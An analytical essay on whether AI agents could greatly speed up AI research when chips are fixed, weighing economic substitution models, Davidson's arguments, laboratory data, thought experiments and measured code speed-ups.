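Small errors in the estimated share of time researchers spend waiting can greatly change a forecast. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questions a reported fourfold productivity gain at Anthropic from Mythos, one of the company's 2026 models. Redwood also disputes how much such a gain would speed up AI progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace of progress this way would take a gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed, or about fortyfold. Redwood guesses that it would be enough for people to work about five times as fast.

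The two estimates are close together when converted into shares of time spent waiting. Doubling the pace requires a fivefold speed-up of labour if waiting takes up 37.5% of the time, and a fortyfold speed-up if it takes up about 49%. Above 50%, no speed-up of labour is enough. The conversion is only illustrative, because AI progress as a whole isn't a single project in which one step follows another. But it shows that an error of about 11 percentage points in the waiting share could account for the whole disagreement. Answers from Forethought's researchers imply shares from 6% to 66%.

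### Standalone work is unmeasured

None of these sources measured how much time researchers spend on standalone work, and none supports even a rough range. The categories that Anthropic and Owen used combine standalone work with work on new runs. "Data science", for example, includes both plotting last night's runs and refitting results from years ago.

The share also depends on what counts as compute-light work. In the invented week, refitting older results takes two hours, or 5% of the time. Analysing the twelve new results takes five hours and also needs no further compute, so counting it as standalone work would raise the share to 17.5%. But those five hours belong with the runs, because without the sweep there would have been nothing to analyse.

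The interviews contain opinions about the value of such work but no estimates of the hours researchers spend on it. One of Forethought's researchers argued that analysing past experiments gives only limited guidance for future research. Another suggestion was that AI models could review the entire research literature, which no person can do, and share ideas across the research community.

Measuring the share seems feasible. A laboratory could ask its researchers to log their time for a few weeks and mark whether the work in each entry would still have had value if no run had followed. It could also apply this question to written records like those Anthropic used for its index, although if an AI did the rating, people would probably need to check a sample.

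The result would still describe how researchers work now, when most of them have chips to use. If the share were 5%, researchers might be neglecting old data because new experiments are more rewarding, which would leave plenty of work for thousands of AI agents. Or they might already have done most of the reanalysis worth doing, and the agents would soon run out of work. To find out which is true, a laboratory would have to give a team more time but no more chips, and see how long the team kept producing useful results.

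## How far such work extends useful labour when compute is fixed

Nobody has published an experiment that gave a research team far more labour and no more chips. The evidence consists of economic models, a thought experiment and some measurements of AI agents. People who have studied the question disagree about whether a thousandfold increase in labour would double the pace of research or multiply it by thirty.

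### An invented laboratory with ten times the labour

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory has enough chips for 1,000 training runs a week, but faults spoil 300 of them, leaving 700 useful runs. AI agents then increase the laboratory's labour tenfold, while the number of chips stays the same.

| Change | Useful runs a week | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 700 | 1.00 |
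| The new workers catch every fault | 1,000 | 1.43 |
| They also double the speed of the code | 2,000 | 2.86 |
| The AI workers take 20% of the chips | 1,600 | 2.29 |

Ten times the labour has given the laboratory 2.29 times as many useful runs. If it doubled its AI workforce again, the agents would use 40% of the chips and leave enough for 1,200 useful runs, so the new agents would have to make the code another third faster to keep the number of useful runs from falling. If the agents used 65% of the chips without any further speedup, the laboratory would be back at 700 useful runs.

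Standalone work adds results that the table leaves out. Suppose researchers could answer 100 more worthwhile questions from the laboratory's old data. The original staff answered two a week, so ten times the labour would answer 20 a week and finish in five weeks. After that, the laboratory can only reanalyse data from new runs, which are limited by its chips.

The order of magnitude is plausible. Removing all the waste that ComputeWise measured would have let the agents do almost twice as much needed work on the same compute. Sharing runs between questions can save more when the changes being tested don't interact. Human checking could also limit the laboratory's output before chips do.

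Fixing faults helps only until there are none left, but a laboratory might be able to keep reducing the compute its runs need. Most of the disagreement is about whether those reductions can continue.

### A formula with a ceiling

Economists use a standard formula to describe how well one input can replace another:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is experiment compute and L is labour. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of compute, and ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. If ρ is negative, each input limits how much the other can add to Y. In that case, L^ρ shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, leaving only aK^ρ in the brackets, so Y can never exceed a^(1/ρ)·K.

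If K and L are both set to 1 for today and a = 0.5, the pace of progress is also 1. The table shows the pace after labour grows while compute stays fixed.

| ρ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 1.41 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |

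If the invented laboratory has no further improvements to make, its ceiling is 2.86, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.66.

Researchers at Epoch AI used the formula to argue against a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more chips. Their value of ρ, about −0.4, comes from an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Forethought reports that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between roughly 2 and 100 times the present pace.

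The ceiling also depends heavily on a, the weight of compute in the formula, which Forethought sets at 0.5 for convenience. An efficient company divides its spending between compute and labour in proportion to their weights. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. That would give compute a weight of about two thirds, which lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to 7.6.

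### Davidson's case that labour can replace compute

In the Forethought note, Tom Davidson argues that economists' estimates overstate the bottleneck in AI research. The estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands or more. They also count additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would advance six times faster if every researcher were as good as a company's best instead of its median.

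He also points out that estimates over longer periods tend to put ρ closer to zero. One explanation, from the economist Charles Jones, is that companies with a sudden surplus of workers can't use them well at first but later invent methods that suit the new balance. Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI workers could complete that adjustment in days or weeks.

The most important argument for the invented laboratory is that progress needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. Better software would then keep increasing the number of experiments the laboratory could run, and the doubling in the table could happen many times. Davidson adds that there are several routes to better AI, such as extrapolating from small runs or building better software around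 existing models, and only one has to work without much compute.

He also finds the low ceilings implausible. He thinks unlimited labour of the highest quality could surely speed up AI software more than tenfold, and probably more than thirtyfold, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This is the weakest part of his case, because it assumes how much abundant labour could do with today's chips, which the formula was meant to estimate.

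Forethought's own interviews suggest lower values of ρ. The researchers interviewed expected 900 times the labour to speed up past projects by between 1.5 and 11 times. With a = 0.5, the formula gives a tenfold speed-up if ρ is about −0.2 and a 1.5-fold speed-up if ρ is about −1.7. This conversion is rough, but even the optimistic answers only reach the edge of Davidson's range.

Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, better software could raise effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He expects bottlenecks to matter little at first but possibly a great deal later. This matches the formula, in which values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown enormously.

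### The case that large experiments set the pace

The main reply to Davidson is that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, because ideas that help small models sometimes fail or do harm in large ones. More efficient software doesn't allow more of these experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the laboratory will use the gain to train a more capable model, and an experiment close to that model's size will take as many chips as before.

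On this view, doubling code speed lets the invented laboratory train more ambitious models but doesn't give it more of the experiments that count. Removing the faults still raises the number of useful runs to 1,000, but the AI workers then use a fifth of the chips. That leaves 800 useful runs, only 1.14 times as many as the laboratory started with.

Davidson answers that if near-full-scale experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed over the past decade, and it did not. Over that period the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of these experiments anyone could run fell.

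That reply is less decisive than it looks, because other things changed at the same time. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have recently grown two- to threefold a year, and the extra people may have made up for the missing experiments. Larger runs may also have helped researchers find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues in which the efficiency of pretraining, the main stage of training on text, improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A laboratory that experimented only on small models might have missed much of the improvement.

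People who think large experiments determine the pace of AI research also doubt that researchers could have invented today's reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, however many experiments they ran. They think those models were too weak to show whether the methods worked.

A laboratory with abundant labour could avoid the problem by keeping its models small. If it aimed for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁸, it could run many experiments near full size. By one rough estimate, it would give up a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which a much faster research programme might recover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected more compute every year, and that a laboratory with fixed chips would have a reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs.

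### Why estimates from laboratory data conflict

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to try to measure how well labour replaces compute. They had 27 observations, one per company per year, although the years they list add up to only 25.

Their method relies on prices. Suppose wages rise 10% relative to the price of computing. A company that minimises its costs will then buy about σ × 10% more compute per employee, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, equal to 1/(1−ρ), and measures how easily compute replaces labour. If σ is above 1, either input can largely replace the other. If it is below 1, a shortage of either holds the company back.

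They estimated σ in two ways:

| What labour is combined with | Estimate of σ | Corresponding ρ | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 2.58 | 0.61 | None |
| Number of near-full-scale experiments | −0.10, which means about zero | Minus infinity | Today's pace |

The estimated σ is negative, which is impossible in the model, but it is within its margin of error of zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding large experiments achieves nothing.

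Estimates of whether compute replaces research labour conflict because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest training runs became more expensive. Laboratories shifted their spending towards compute. If researchers need compute in general, they were buying more of something that was getting cheaper, which economists would interpret as evidence that it replaces labour. If they need full-sized experiments, the spending shifted towards something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that laboratories can't do without it.

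Whitfill and Wu point out that accounting for the size of training runs changed the estimate a great deal, which shouldn't have happened if compute in general were the right measure. That slightly favours the version with large experiments, but they don't choose between the two.

The data can't support a choice between the estimates. The laboratories don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments constant, although that number is the input the second estimate is supposed to examine. Once the regression accounts for training compute, only headcount is left to explain. The second estimate therefore measures how staff numbers changed with relative prices and contains no independent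 information about experiments.

The assumed ratio may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in the same year. Different definitions of "training" probably explain some of the difference between the two ratios. An error that stayed the same every year wouldn't bias the results, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the error was constant.

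### The slow company

A 2025 thought experiment is meant to get around the missing data by exploring what a company would lose if it had less labour. It compares three imaginary companies, each with 10 million years of Nvidia H100 GPU time.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
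| Quality of staff | Median for a leading AI company | Mixed, with some of the best | All equal to the world's best 100 |
| H100 GPUs | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI workers think 50 times as fast as people. They experience one calendar year as 50 years, so in each year they experience, the company's 10 million GPUs do only as much computing as 200,000 would in a calendar year.

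Most people expect SlowCorp to achieve very little in its week, even with 625,000 GPUs for each employee. The thought experiment's proponents guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of its year or less. They argue that nothing is special about the amount of labour companies have now, so if cutting labour would slow progress at least tenfold, the similar jump from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should speed it up about as much. Their best guess is a factor of 20.

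To support the symmetry, they imagine aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people do. An ordinary human company would look like AutomatedCorp to these aliens, who might doubt that such fast workers could achieve much with so few chips. The aliens would be wrong, and people who doubt AutomatedCorp may be making the same mistake.

The formula isn't symmetric in this way when ρ is negative. With ρ = −1 and a = 0.5, a company with a 250th of the normal labour makes progress about 125 times as slowly, while one with 2,500 times the labour goes less than twice as fast. The intuition about SlowCorp is therefore consistent with a tight compute bottleneck. It is evidence against such a bottleneck only if today's balance of labour and compute is arbitrary. One reason to think it isn't is that companies can move money from chips to salaries when labour is scarce. The proponents answer that companies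 can't buy much faster or better employees at any price, and that research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without research breaking down.

Another objection is that SlowCorp would fail for reasons unrelated to labour. A large training run normally takes longer than a week, and using ten times as many chips doesn't make it ten times as fast. A company that had always worked under these conditions would also have developed shorter runs and automated much more of its work. SlowCorp would then lose less than most people imagine, and by symmetry AutomatedCorp would gain less. The proponents tell readers to set aside the problem of long runs by imagining chips that are 50 times as fast, but that makes the case harder to judge by intuition.

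Large groups also duplicate each other's work. A thousand AI teams might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Even under the harshest penalty for duplication that the proponents had seen in the economics literature, 50 times as many workers would still provide about five times as much useful labour. The penalty also doesn't reduce their advantage in speed.

The comparison doesn't seem to subtract the compute that runs the AI workers. Its proponents assume that one second of AI thinking takes a fifth of a second on an H100. At that rate, 200,000 workers at 50 times human speed need 2 million GPUs. That is 20% of the company's total, which happens to be the same share as in the invented laboratory.

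### How far faster training code carries over

The invented laboratory doubled the speed of its code, and AI agents have achieved much larger speed-ups in tests. *When AI builds itself* reports an Anthropic test in which Claude has to make training code run faster. The speed-up Claude achieved rose from about 3 times to about 52 times within a year.

If a laboratory could speed up its own code 52 times, as in Anthropic's test, it could run 52 experiments with the compute that one takes now. But code that can run 52 times as fast must have been very slow, and leading laboratories have spent years optimising theirs. On the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had been improving the code for almost two years, Claude Opus 4.8 found a real speed-up of about 1.5%. The two tests set different tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but most production code is probably much closer to the speedrun's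 code than to the code in Anthropic's test.

Physical limits also restrict how much faster a program can get. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a low-level program that uses a chip at 50% efficiency, which can get at most twice as fast. Speeding up one part of a run also doesn't speed up the rest. If an agent can make the code that takes half of a run's time 52 times as fast, but the rest stays the same, the whole run gets only 1.96 times as fast.

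Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that can pick apples only up to a certain height. It quickly takes all the apples within reach, and then more hours of picking add nothing. In METR's speedrun study, agents' gains followed this pattern, flattening once spending reached the low thousands of dollars. A better model finds new improvements, but running more copies of the old one doesn't help much.

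As The Decoder notes, the study tested only agents working alone. In most laboratories people direct the agents, and a person who knows which ideas are worth trying might keep the gains growing for longer. AI systems are also getting better at this judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers on research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Better decisions would save compute at any scale because the laboratory would run fewer useless experiments.

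### What AI labour costs in chips

Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of what the median researcher there spends on coding agents. The amount rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would pay for 300 GPU-hours a day, or twelve to thirteen GPUs running continuously. If OpenAI calculated the cost at the prices its customers pay, the real number would be lower.

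*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, combines four estimates and concludes that more efficient models reduce the compute needed for a given AI task about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the AI workers on a fixed fifth of a laboratory's chips could do ten times as much work after two and a half years. The estimates range from about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, so this increase could take anywhere from just over one year to more than five.

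Tadepalli models whether this growth could sustain itself with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. It could only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the efficiency of AI workers, and AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough that people don't slow the rest of the research. For example, if AI can do half of all research tasks, his formula caps the gain from unlimited AI labour at about 6 times present research output. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the cap is about 370 times.

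Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this isn't a probability, because the inputs are too uncertain. In most simulations, efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions. The model counts only inference compute, so it gives an upper bound on what AI labour could do. A laboratory that couldn't run enough large experiments would do worse.

### Whether better models speed up research enough

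Cunningham and colleagues study the same feedback question differently, by calculating how much a one-point gain in capability must raise the productivity of AI research for progress to accelerate by itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and put the threshold at about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's research would have to be about 15% more productive with Opus 4.8 than with Opus 4.7 to reach that threshold.

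They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Claude Code launched in February 2025, and Anthropic's staff later reported being four times as productive with Claude. A 9% gain compounded over 16 points is roughly fourfold.

At 9%, each round of feedback is smaller than the last. Suppose researchers make training algorithms 10% more efficient. In the paper's calibration, this raises the next model's score by about 0.6 points, which makes research about 5.5% more productive. That brings a further efficiency gain of about 5.5%, then one of about 3%, and so on. Together, the gains are still worthwhile.

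Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues, like Redwood Research, doubt the fourfold figure, which staff reported for a different model, Mythos Preview. The figure also measures the effect on people's work, while the calculation needs the effect on research as a whole. If compute is fixed and has half the weight in the formula above, with ρ = 0, four times the labour only doubles the pace of research, a gain of about 4.4% per point. However, the gain per point seems to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

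In a July 2026 note for METR, two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What would separate the views

Davidson and his opponents disagree mainly about whether extra labour can keep making runs smaller or more informative.

| Use of extra labour | If labour can largely replace compute | If large experiments set the pace |
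|---|---|---|
| Studying old data | Helps until the data run out | Helps less, because the old data come from smaller models |
| Preventing wasted runs | One gain, perhaps twofold | The same gain, and smaller if large runs already waste little |
| Making runs smaller or faster | Gains continue as algorithms improve | Gains stop at the smallest run that still predicts the large model |

Some evidence suggests that small runs can predict large ones. Porian and colleagues predicted a good size for Chinchilla from runs with less than a 20,000th of its compute. But they predicted a model's loss, which changes smoothly with scale, and nobody has shown that small runs can predict whether a new way of training a reasoning model will work. Marin's 32-billion-parameter run was unstable even though its smaller trial had gone well.

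A laboratory could test this by measuring twenty proposed changes to its training recipe at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of full scale, then checking the results at full scale. If the smallest runs identified the best changes nearly as well as the largest ones, labour could replace a great deal of compute. The laboratory would have to repeat the test as its models grew, since Davidson's argument depends on the smallest useful experiment taking an ever smaller share of the laboratory's chips.

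Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling labour is too small a change to determine ρ. By the formula above, it raises the pace by a factor of 1.33 if ρ is −1 and 1.41 if ρ is 0, and no manager could tell those apart.

With 100 times the labour, the same two values give factors of 2 and 10. Until recently no laboratory could have given one team that much labour, but with AI agents one could. To test the two values, it would have to give some teams many more agents than others, keep every team's experiment compute the same, and pay for the agents from a separate budget. It would also have to judge the teams by how much they improved its largest models, because both sides expect rapid progress on small ones.
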